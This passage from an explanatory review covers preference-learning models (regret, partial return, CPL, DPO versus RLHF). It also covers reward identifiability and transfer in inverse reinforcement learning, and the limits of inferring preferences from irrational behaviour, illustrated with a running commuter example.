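regret of a clip = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)]

Here V*(s) is the expected return from state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) is the expected return if the person first takes action a and then follows that policy. The bus rider can still expect the best total of −10, so the regret is 0. The person on the phone can now expect −12 at best, so the regret is 2. This model predicts that people will prefer the bus clip 88% of the time.

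*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) introduced the regret model and found that it predicted real people's comparisons better than partial return did. Rewards inferred with the regret model also led to policies that better matched people's wishes.

A third model scores a clip by how much the person's prospects improved, including any reward along the way. It matches the regret model when each action has only one possible outcome, but otherwise good luck can also raise the score. If a commuter doesn't check the timetable and a bus happens to arrive at once, the third model scores the clip highly, while the regret model still lowers the score for not checking.

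### Inverse and contrastive preference learning

Two methods from 2023 extended the idea of learning without a reward network to tasks with many steps. One of them, *Inverse Preference Learning*, trains a network to estimate Q-values, which imply a reward at every step. Training adjusts the Q-values until the implied rewards fit people's comparisons. On simulated robot tasks, the method was competitive with others that had two to ten times as many parameters. But the implied reward and the policy both change during training, which sometimes makes learning less stable than with a fixed reward.

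Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, used the regret model to remove the reward altogether. They relied on a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the policy earns a bonus for spreading its choices. There, the logarithm of the best policy's probability for an action is proportional to the action's advantage, Q* − V*, which is regret with the sign reversed. A clip's total regret can therefore be replaced by the log-probabilities of its actions. Without discounting, and with the bonus weighted at 1, the formula becomes very simple:

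P(clip 1 ≻ clip 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

Here p₁ is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the first clip, and p₂ is the same product for the second clip. If they are 0.72 and 0.18, the policy predicts that people will prefer the first clip 80% of the time. Training adjusts the policy until these predictions fit the recorded preferences. DPO is the special case in which each clip has one action and both clips start from the same state.

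Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if people judge by regret and supply unlimited comparisons. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, including some that favour actions absent from the data, so the researchers add a term that favours actions the data contains.

In tests on six simulated robot-arm tasks, the method without a separate reward model used 2.1 million parameters and took 10.2 hours to train, while a method that fits a reward and then plans with it used 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours. The first method did better on five of the six tasks when the robot received exact positions rather than images and each clip appeared in only one comparison. However, a program generated the comparisons by calculating regret, so the data matched that method's main assumption.

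Results with human comparisons were mixed. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, the method scored 109 and the two reward-based rivals scored 89 and 87. On one for a walking robot, it scored 48 and the rivals scored 72 and 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect the method did worse on the walking robot because a single person labelled the clips using rules planned in advance, which may not have followed regret. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) still uses their formula and gives the same two reasons for avoiding a reward model: people may not judge by total reward, and the reinforcement learning stage is hard to run.

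### Raters can learn to judge differently

If raters can change how they judge, designers could adapt raters to the algorithm instead of looking for the correct model of how people compare outputs. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tried this without aiming to change what people wanted.

In the first experiment, researchers showed raters the partial return or regret of each clip, and the raters' choices followed whichever preference model the researchers had chosen. This can't be done in practice, because it requires already knowing the reward. In the second, they trained raters to apply one of the models. This also worked well, but when raters had to apply the training to a new task, it failed for one of the models, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. In the third, they changed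 only the wording of the question. Raters' choices conformed more closely to the chosen model, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

So people's comparisons depend partly on how the designer asks for them, and data from one study may fit partial return while data from another fits regret. The evidence for regret also comes largely from one circle of researchers. Knox, who helped propose the regret model, also co-wrote *Contrastive Preference Learning* and the paper on the rater experiments.

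The dispute matters less for most language-model training, where a rater usually compares two complete answers to one prompt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the preference models effectively disappear in this case. The dispute would matter more for assistants that carry out long tasks.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, asked why developers of leading language models still fit a reward model when DPO is simpler. A reward model can't contain information about people's preferences that wasn't in the comparisons or the starting model. Text that the policy generates during training adds no human judgements either. On this argument, fitting a reward model first can only lose information.

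Their first theorem gives conditions under which RLHF and direct training on comparisons produce the same policy. A policy can act as a reward model if we score each text by adding up the log-probabilities the policy gives to its tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the reward network can represent all the scores that policies can produce this way, and no others, then RLHF's first stage and direct training search the same set of functions for the one that best fits the same data, so they find the same one. RLHF's second stage then looks for the policy that this reward implies, which direct training has already found.

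The theorem assumes that every search finds the exact optimum and that there is no reference policy. A second version adds a reference policy and shows that RLHF is then equivalent to DPO, provided the policy network can represent the best solution. Both results hold regardless of how few comparisons there are or which outputs they cover.

### The gap in practice

Swamy and colleagues then tried to reproduce these conditions with Pythia language models, using human comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained the reward model from the same starting model and on the same comparisons as DPO, adding only a final layer that outputs a single score.

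One experiment compared offline training, which uses the recorded pairs, with online training, which uses new text from the model being trained. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new training pair. Both versions used the DPO formula with the same settings, and neither received extra human data.

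The version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2 | not tested |
| Online, from the supervised start | 56.1 | 60.8 |
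| Online, from the DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

For the smaller model, the online version was 6.4 points ahead after one round of training and 7.1 points ahead after two. Each evaluation used 600 posts, which gives a standard error of about two points for one run, so either gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.4-point difference between the two online versions of the larger model could easily be due to chance. The online version also scored better on the training objective itself, which doesn't depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

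The researchers tested several explanations for the gap:

- Extra text might make the best policy easier to find. But nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training raised the win rates only from 56.1 to 56.6 and from 60.8 to 61.2.
- Reward models might make better use of varied data. But the gap remained when all the recorded summaries came from one model and GPT-4o chose the winners. DPO then scored 56.8, and online training from the DPO model scored 65.2.
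- The online version might stay closer to the reference policy. Other researchers have proved that this can matter, but both versions here used the same penalty.

Another possibility is that reward models generalise better than policies. The experiments supported this, as the ordinary reward model predicted unseen comparisons better than a policy used as a reward model, and also ranked new summaries better. Swamy and colleagues point out that this leaves open why reward models would generalise better, since both networks had the same starting point and data.

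### Judging an answer and writing one

Their explanation is a generation–verification gap, where judging an output can be simpler than producing a good one. For example, you can judge a path through a maze just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce that path you have to know which way to turn at every junction.

Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when the network is large enough to represent both. If the rule behind people's comparisons is simple, a reward model can learn it from relatively little data. Online training then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the recorded comparisons but are not best for any simple reward. This would explain how training a separate reward model could help even though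 it adds no information. Joshi and colleagues' method for learning from demonstrations similarly assumes that the rule for a correct answer is simpler than any demonstrator's way of choosing one.

Rewards and policies can be translated into each other, but one can still be harder to learn than the other. A reward model scores a finished summary, while a policy choosing the first word has to account for how the rest will turn out, so in effect it has to learn Q-values. Converting Q-values to probabilities takes only an exponential and a division, but deriving either from a reward requires planning.

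Swamy and colleagues also offer evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They had a policy write several summaries and kept the one that a reward model ranked highest. When the policy had 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion worked almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. Using a larger policy, however, did improve the results.

### Two attempts to close the gap

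If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when writing is no harder than judging. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes two tests of this, both with the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

The first test cut the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and the reference summaries, and judged the results. Against the reference summaries, the supervised model won 6.3% of comparisons, the DPO model won 21.9%, and the DPO model with further online training won 23.2%. Online training added 1.3 percentage points, compared with 9.6 for summaries of ordinary length.

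The second test made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words in a summary also appear, in the same order, in a hidden reference summary. A reward model would need the hidden text to score a summary exactly, and a policy with that text could copy it. DPO scored 0.354 and online training scored 0.352. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so the DPO model could still be improved.

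Both results match the prediction. GPT-4o's labels can't explain the first, because online training with such labels had gained 8.4 points on ordinary summaries. But both results could have other explanations. The researchers drew the 25 samples with very little randomness, so many of the two-word summaries may have been nearly identical, leaving the reward model little to rank. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been poor because it wasn't given the text that determined the score. Online training with a poor reward model would not help even if writing were much harder than judging.

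Neither test measures how complicated a reward or a policy is, and all the results for comparisons come from short summarisation tasks. Swamy and colleagues expect reward models to have a larger advantage on long tasks, such as extended conversations or robot control, which these experiments did not cover. They also assume a Bradley–Terry reward, which can't represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

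### When each method wins

A reward model helps only if it can represent what people care about. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out what happens when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

The commuter example illustrates all four cases. Suppose half the mornings are dry and half are wet. The bus's reward is 6 points higher than a taxi's on dry mornings and 2 points lower on wet ones, so the commuter prefers the bus in 99.8% of dry-morning comparisons and 12% of wet-morning ones. The assistant starts by booking the bus and the taxi equally often, and λ is 1. The table gives the average reward, counting a taxi as zero, minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

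| | Reward model can use the weather | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can use the weather | RLHF 2.37, DPO 2.37 | RLHF 1.11, DPO 2.37 |
| Policy can't | RLHF 1.43, DPO 1.11 | RLHF 1.11, DPO 1.11 |

When only the policy ignores the weather, it must book the bus with the same probability every morning. In RLHF, the reward model has learned that the bus is worth +6 on dry mornings and −2 on others, an average of +2, so the policy books it 88% of the time. DPO matches the overall share of comparisons that the bus wins, which is 56%. That share barely reflects the strength of the dry-morning preference, because the bus would win almost every dry-morning comparison even if the preference were much weaker.

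When the policy can use the weather but the reward model cannot, RLHF fits a single reward difference to the 56% preference for the bus and books it at that rate whatever the weather. DPO learns the right policy for each type of weather.

Shi and colleagues prove the general version. RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better, when only the policy is too limited, and the reverse is true when only the reward model is. If both are too limited, either method can win, unless the policy and reward model have matching limits. In that case the two methods tie, as Swamy and colleagues' theorem would suggest, and a version of DPO that collects new preference judgements on the policy's latest outputs can beat both. This differs from Swamy and colleagues' online training, in which a reward model fitted to the old comparisons supplied the labels.

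With limited data, the reward model can have an advantage even when neither network is too small. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token outputs where only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, a reward learner that looks for a small set of relevant features has an error of order k · ln(d) / n, while DPO's is at least of order d / n. DPO can't exploit the small number of relevant features because its policy also has to account for what the second token will be, which mixes those features with many others.

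For 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, and a million comparisons, these expressions give about 0.00007 for reward learning and 0.001 for DPO, ignoring constants. But achieving the lower figure requires searching over sets of features, which is impractical at scale. The practical alternative has a guarantee of order √(k · ln(d) / n), or about 0.008, which is worse than DPO's figure. The lower limit for DPO also applies only when n is at least roughly d². The proof therefore shows that reward learning can need less data in principle, but not that an efficient algorithm can achieve this.

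Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, agreed with the theory. Shi and colleagues treated an existing reward model as the true reward, then weakened either the policy or the learned reward model by freezing some of its layers. RLHF did better than DPO when the policy was weakened and worse when the reward model was. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model was also more accurate than the reward implied by DPO, especially when data were scarce.

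### Disputed readings and later work

Shi and colleagues use their theory to suggest that DPO beat PPO in 2023 because PPO's reward model was weak. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also beat PPO on the film reviews when PPO had the true reward. PPO may have failed to find the best policy.

They also disagree with Swamy and colleagues about why online training didn't help in the ROUGE-L test. They say the policy network could not represent the best policy. Their theorem for this case assumes that the new pairs have accurate preference labels, but a learned reward model labelled the pairs in the test, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Training the same network on different amounts of accurately labelled new text would help to distinguish the two explanations.

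*DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model but proposes an alternative to the reinforcement learning that follows. It multiplies the policy's probability for each answer in a list of candidates by an exponential of that answer's reward, rescales the results to add up to one, and trains the policy to match them. This is the formula for π* from the DPO derivation, applied to a short list where the sum Z is easy to compute.

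Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, using pairs of answers from a public dataset. It ranked the preferred answer higher in 56.0% of unseen pairs, compared with 52.4% for DPO and 50% for guessing. They call the result preliminary and acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because their method had a reward model to learn from and DPO did not. They propose a fairer comparison with PPO, using the same reward model.

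## How much do actions reveal about the reward behind them?

Many reward functions can fit a person's choices equally well, even if an observer has unlimited records of those choices and knows exactly how the person turns rewards into choices. It rarely matters which of these functions a machine uses while circumstances stay the same, but if a fare, a road or the machine's planning horizon changes, two of them can lead to opposite decisions.

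Real observers have limited records of behaviour and only a rough idea of the decision rule behind it. If we assume unlimited records and a known decision rule, we can see which ambiguities would remain however much data they collected.

### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

Ng and Russell found that a reward of zero for everything fits the record of anyone assumed to always take a best action. Under Boltzmann choice, the commuter's record rules this reward out, because a commuter with zero reward for everything would take the bus on only half of all mornings. The frequency of occasional lapses therefore indicates how much worse the other option is.

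Under Boltzmann choice, though, actions don't reveal the scale of the reward unless the observer also knows β, as with the commuter's 80% record. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, rescaling the reward preserves the ranking of policies, so an unknown scale does little harm when a machine serves one person. It would matter if a machine had to weigh one passenger's reward against another's, because a passenger who chose more consistently could seem to care more.

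Even when the observer knows β, choices don't show at which step the reward arrives. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based shaping, which moves reward from one step to another without changing which policies are best:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the state that follows action a, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ (phi) can assign any number to each state. Entering a state with a high potential adds to the reward, and leaving it subtracts from the reward. Over an infinite sequence of actions, these changes cancel out, except for the potential of the starting state, which no action can affect.

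An example with two states, home and office, shows this. At each step, a commuter either stays put or takes the bus to the other place. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(office) = 20.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Bus to the office | −10 | −10 + 18 = 8 |
| Stay at the office | 3 | 3 + 18 − 20 = 1 |
| Bus home | −10 | −10 − 20 = −30 |

Going to the office and staying there is worth −10 + 27 = 17 under the original reward and 8 + 9 = 17 under the shaped one. Staying at home is worth 0 under both. A commuter who starts at the office gets 20 points less under the shaped reward whatever they do, so their choices don't change. Boltzmann choices also stay the same, because they depend only on differences in value between actions. So no record of behaviour from this environment can show whether the commuter hates the bus ride or enjoys it.

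Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward behind an observed policy π. They assume a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for spreading their choices, as in maximum causal entropy IRL:

r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a) v(s′)

The observer can set v(s) to any number in each state, and each setting gives a reward that produces exactly the same policy. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves n numbers that the observer can choose freely, one for each state. In the example there are four rewards and two independent probabilities, so the observer can choose two numbers.

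The free numbers are the values of the states. An action's appeal is its immediate reward plus the value of the states it leads to, and the choice reveals only the total.

### What each kind of data leaves open

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended this analysis to other kinds of data. For each kind, they worked out which changes to the reward would leave the data the same, even with an unlimited amount of it. They then asked which of those changes would also preserve what the reward is used to find, such as the best policy. If all of them would, the ambiguity is harmless for that use.

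Skalse and colleagues also list an ambiguity that arises when an action has several possible outcomes. If a bus is late half the time, a reward of −10 for every ride has the same average as −8 for an on-time ride and −12 for a late one. They call a change that preserves this average S′-redistribution.

| Unlimited data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Choices of someone who takes all the best actions and no others | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
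| Boltzmann choices in every state, with β known | Shaping; redistribution between outcomes |
| Exact returns of whole courses of action | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of action | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible steps |
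| Noise-free comparisons of clips of any length | At least the scale; in some environments, everything except the order and sign of the rewards |

Noisy comparisons of clips reveal the most about the reward because a clip can be a single step, or even empty. An empty clip has a return of zero, so comparing it many times with a clip of one bus ride would reveal the reward for the ride. This works only if the noise has exactly the Boltzmann form and people judge clips by total reward, and the experiments on regret cast doubt on the second assumption. If all the clips are the same length, as is common, the comparisons also can't detect a constant added to the reward for every step.

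Most of these ambiguities don't affect which policy is best in the same environment. Noise-free comparisons are the exception, because they reveal only the order of preferences. Suppose the commuter prefers a taxi that arrives to a bus, and a bus to waiting for a taxi that never comes. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 fit these preferences, and so do 10, 1 and 0. If taxis turn up half the time, calling one is worth 5 on average, which is less than the bus's 9 under the first set of rewards but more than its 1 under the second.

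A machine that can't find the best policy also needs to know how the other policies rank. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a perfect chooser's choices don't determine this ranking, except in a problem with one state and two actions. If the commuter always takes the bus, the record doesn't show whether a taxi or a walk is second best. Boltzmann choices determine the whole ranking, as long as the environment stays the same.

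### When a cloned policy is enough

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that, under the Boltzmann-type model above with β known, behaviour alone determines the difference in value between any two policies from any starting state. This holds as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor don't change. In the two-state example, going to the office for good beats staying at home by 17 points under both rewards. For someone already at the office, staying there beats going home for good by 40 points under both.

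The logarithm of the cloned policy's probabilities is one reward that gives the right differences. An assistant could therefore clone the commuter's policy, score each action by the logarithm of its probability, and plan with those scores. The resulting policy could be better than the commuter's erratic one, even though the assistant never learned how much the commuter values a minute.

The result requires the commuter to take every action some of the time, and the assistant to know what each action leads to. Rare actions are also hard to score. If the commuter takes a taxi three times in a thousand mornings instead of once, the logarithm changes by 1.1, almost as much as the gap between an 80% bus share and an even split.

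According to the paper, exact rewards are necessary for predictions under different transition probabilities or discount factors, and for interpreting the reward itself. To find them, an observer needs more information, such as the true reward for one action in each state. Economists often assume that the reward for doing nothing is zero. In the two-state example, this assumption supplies the two missing numbers, but it is wrong because staying at the office is really worth 3. The observer would conclude that the bus ride to the office is worth +17.

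Even a correct assumption of this kind doesn't make the estimate precise. In simulations where one action had a reward of zero, the paper's method estimated rewards that correlated with the true ones at 0.66 after 200 recorded runs and 0.73 after 1,000.

### Small changes and opposite decisions

The two rewards in the example lead to the same choice only because the machine discounts the future at the same rate as the commuter. If it plans with γ = 0.5 instead, going to the office is worth −10 + 3 = −7 under the original reward, so the machine stays at home. Under the shaped reward, going is worth 8 + 1 = 9, so the machine goes.

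A change in the environment can do the same. Suppose a flood makes every bus to the office turn back. Under the original reward, boarding one now loses 10 points and gains none. A machine that had stored a value of 8 for taking the bus would keep boarding, because the 8 includes 18 points for an arrival that no longer happens.

Attaching the 18 points to the arrival instead of the boarding would make shaping cancel out in any environment with the same discount factor, but redistribution would still be a problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot on a slippery grid, where a move to the right is equally likely to end directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. A reward of +1 for every outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for landing directly to the right and +2 for landing on either diagonal. On a dry floor the robot always lands directly to the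 right, so the first reward favours the move and the second penalises it.

Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, removes the guarantee that a learned reward will lead to the right policy. Any change in the discount factor also removes it, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. Some rewards that fit the original data perfectly rank policies in the new environment as differently from the true reward as their measure allows.

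This is a worst case, and it depends on allowing rewards of any size. If 1% of buses turn back, the shaped reward above overvalues boarding by 0.9 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.18 points, too little to change any decision. A potential of −20,000 at the office would fit the old behaviour equally well but undervalue boarding by 180 points, enough to keep the machine at home. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that when rewards are limited in size and depend only on the state and action, a reward learned from one expert still works after a small enough change in the environment.

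### Watching people in more than one environment

The changes that expose a wrong reward can also help an observer rule it out. A second commuter with the same rewards might discount the future at 0.5. This person would stay at home under the original reward but go to the office under the shaped one, so watching them shows which of the two is right.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that if two people share a reward function but have different discount factors, or face sufficiently different transition probabilities, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. The environments differ enough if the only shaping consistent with both policies is adding the same number everywhere. The constant has no effect on a task that never ends, but it would matter if actions could prolong the task, since a bonus for every step would favour the longest route.

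Observing one person can be enough to identify the reward if the task ends at a known time, because the future counts for less as the end approaches. On the last step, the commuter stays at home under the original reward and takes the bus under the shaped one. Cao and colleagues show that such behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant when the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the person's actions can lead to a wide enough range of states.

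*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on watching two experts with the same reward. It tests whether two environments differ enough by computing the rank of a matrix, which gives a yes-or-no answer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this answer can mislead an observer with limited data. In their example, a person prefers one of two places, but their actions don't affect where they go in one environment and barely affect it in the other. The pair of environments passes the test, yet a reward for being in the wrong place explains the recorded behaviour in both almost perfectly. A machine that uses that reward in an environment where actions do matter then heads for the wrong place.

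The same problem would arise if the commuter's two recorded taxi fares were £12 and £12.10. In principle, they would determine the weight on a pound just as well as £12 and £17. But the weight is about 0.31, and with 100 mornings at each fare, its standard error would be about 3.5 instead of 0.10. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with angles that measure how different two environments are. They show that sufficiently different environments give a reward that transfers to any transition probabilities.

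An observer who can choose the environments can learn even more about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by robotics, where a laboratory can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. The paper's algorithm first requests demonstrations in every available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it requests more demonstrations in the environments where the remaining uncertainty would most harm the resulting policy.

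In their experiments, this approach learned an equally transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed, and its reward also outperformed theirs in environments the learner had not seen. The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that β is known. For the commuter, a similar approach would be to look for mornings when roadworks slow the bus, since the recorded journey times never varied.

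### When the taxi costs £4

Economists have long had a reason to study the reward as well as the behaviour. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when the policies around them change, so a model fitted to the old rules will give wrong predictions about a new policy, such as a fare cut.

Suppose the commuter's taxi now costs £4 instead of £12. A copier that learned from the £12 mornings and has no input for the fare still predicts the bus 80% of the time. The taxi now costs £2 more than the bus and saves 25 minutes. With the weights fitted earlier, 0.31 per pound and 0.069 per minute, the bus's advantage is 2 × 0.31 − 25 × 0.069, or about −1.11, so the predicted bus share falls to 1 / (1 + exp(1.11)), or about 25%.

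Most of this apparent advantage of inferring a reward comes from assuming that every pound counts equally. A copier that took the fare as an input and fitted a straight line to the log-odds of taking the bus would also predict 25%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version in their 2026 paper on fast rates, showing that IRL and cloning are the same problem if the candidate rewards are just the logarithms of a set of policies. IRL can still add a restriction on the reward, such as requiring it to be a weighted sum of a few features.

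A different restriction can give a different prediction from the same record. The commuter might respond to the ratio of the fares rather than the difference, so that going from £2 to £4 matters as much as going from £6 to £12. In that case, the two observed bus shares of 80% and 95% imply a share of only 3% at £4. Both versions fit the record exactly, so the record is no evidence for one over the other.

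The prediction also extrapolates a long way, from fares of £12 and £17 to one of £4. Even if every pound does count equally, 100 mornings of data at each of the two higher fares give a 95% interval of about 5% to 69% for the bus share at £4. The calculation assumes that only the fare changes. If cheap taxis attracted so many passengers that the commuter had to wait 20 minutes for one, the predicted bus share would be 57%.

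On the other hand, the £4 prediction doesn't depend on what a minute is worth. The journey times were the same on every recorded morning, so the 1.73 points that offset the taxi's higher fare might come from the comfort of a private car instead of the 25 minutes saved. The predicted bus share would be 25% either way. But the source of the points affects the choice between the bus and the new tram, which costs £4 and takes 25 minutes. The tram is better than the bus if the points come from time, but if they come from the comfort of a private car, it costs £2 more with no added benefit. Ng and Russell's claim that rewards are the most transferable description of a task therefore holds for some changes and not others, even with a single fitted reward.

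### Evidence from roads and simulated robots

The best evidence of transfer in transport comes from predicting trips to new destinations on a familiar network. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review work on how people choose routes and plan their days. One study they cite learned rewards from Shanghai taxi movements and predicted routes to destinations left out of training. Another planned routes on road networks with hundreds of millions of states, but a navigation platform had chosen the routes in its data, so they didn't necessarily reflect drivers' preferences.

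Tran and colleagues found much less evidence about how well learned rewards predict responses to real tolls or closures, or behaviour on a different road network. The Shanghai result doesn't fill this gap, because a new destination doesn't change the roads, the prices or the drivers. So researchers have done the least testing on changes like the commuter's fare cut, where a learned reward should be most useful.

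Predictions from an inferred reward might fail because the same recorded behaviour can have different causes. A driver who takes a detour around a toll road may dislike the toll, need to drop a child at school, lack a suitable vehicle, not know about the faster road, or be avoiding traffic. A gap in the GPS record could also make an ordinary trip look like a detour. A flexible enough reward can fit all of these cases as if they reflected preferences. If the toll fell, only the drivers who minded the price would have a reason to change their route.

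Simulated robots provide a more direct test, because researchers know the true reward and can change the robot or its surroundings. In 2018 Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine learned rewards from demonstrations by a four-legged robot, then disabled two of its legs and trained it again. With a reward that depended only on the state, the damaged robot learned to move forward, although not as well as with the true reward. A reward that also depended on the action failed, as did the policy copied from the undamaged robot. The results were similar in a maze where the researchers moved a barrier, except that the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one.

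This agrees with the theory, since a reward that can't depend on the action allows much less shaping. The restriction suits tasks in which only the robot's position or movement matters. It wouldn't suit a commuter who dislikes the bus ride itself, unless the designer made being on the bus a separate state.

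## What can be inferred from people who make mistakes or are still learning?

A commuter who takes a taxi one morning in five may enjoy the change, or may oversleep and miss the bus. An assistant should book the taxi in the first case and set an earlier alarm in the second, but the record of journeys is the same in both. Even an observer who knows exactly how a person turns rewards into choices can't fully determine the reward from those choices. In practice, observers also have to infer this decision rule from the same behaviour.

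### Three useless explanations that fit perfectly

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's good sense, biases and bad habits. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) is the policy the observer sees. To separate the problem of inferring R from the problem of limited data, the paper assumes the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

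Three compatible pairs are simple enough for anyone who knows the policy to write down. The table shows them for the commuter who takes a taxi exactly when it rains.

| Reward function | Planner | What an assistant with this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Bus when dry and taxi when wet, whatever the reward | Book anything |
| 1 for the bus when dry or a taxi when wet, 0 otherwise | Take the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the commuter |
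| −1 for the bus when dry or a taxi when wet, 0 otherwise | Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | Book taxis when dry and buses when wet |

The ordinary explanation, that the commuter dislikes both spending money and getting wet, fits the record no better than these three. Every possible reward function fits, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the recorded behaviour. Watching the commuter in a second city can determine the reward when the decision rule is known, but it doesn't help here, because such a planner can specify the behaviour in that city too.

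Hedging can reduce the worst possible loss but not eliminate it. Suppose the rewards for the bus and the taxi each lie somewhere between −1 and 1. An assistant that always books the bus could lose 2 points a day, if the bus is worth −1 and the taxi 1. Tossing a coin each day limits the average loss to 1 point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that for any policy, some reward function makes it fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

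### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward, and find that this favours the useless pairs.

Suppose the shortest program for the commuter's policy is 10,000 characters long. The first pair in the table might take 10,050, since it needs only the policy, a line that sets the reward to zero and a line that makes the planner ignore the reward. No compatible pair can be much shorter than 10,000 characters, because adding one line that applies the planner to the reward turns the pair into a program for the policy. The useless pairs are therefore about as short as any pair can be.

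Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible pair has to contain more information because it also specifies which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would have to explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds, so the policy alone doesn't seem to determine which actions are irrational.

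This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour may in fact compute what they want and then how they try to get it. Even then, simplicity would not distinguish that reward from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is unchanged and the program is barely longer. Under this reversed reward, the commuter wants to waste money and get soaked, but is consistently bad at doing either.

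Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the useless pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex rules out the three pairs in the table, but still allows mixtures that use one pair in some situations and another pair in others.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern what counts as a reasonable reward or a reasonable way of pursuing it. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be. One such assumption is that people are usually more likely to choose better options. Boltzmann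 choice is a precise version of this assumption, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) avoids the result, but only by relying on an assumption that the choices themselves can't confirm.

How a person reaches a decision may also be evidence of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. The player may want the money, and expect to win because few hands could beat theirs. Or they may want to flatter the opponent by losing, and expect to lose because the opponent looks sure. The two rewards are opposites, but both lead to the same call. If we could inspect the player's reasoning, we could see whether they estimated their chance of winning from the cards or from the opponent's manner, and whether they called when that chance was high or low.

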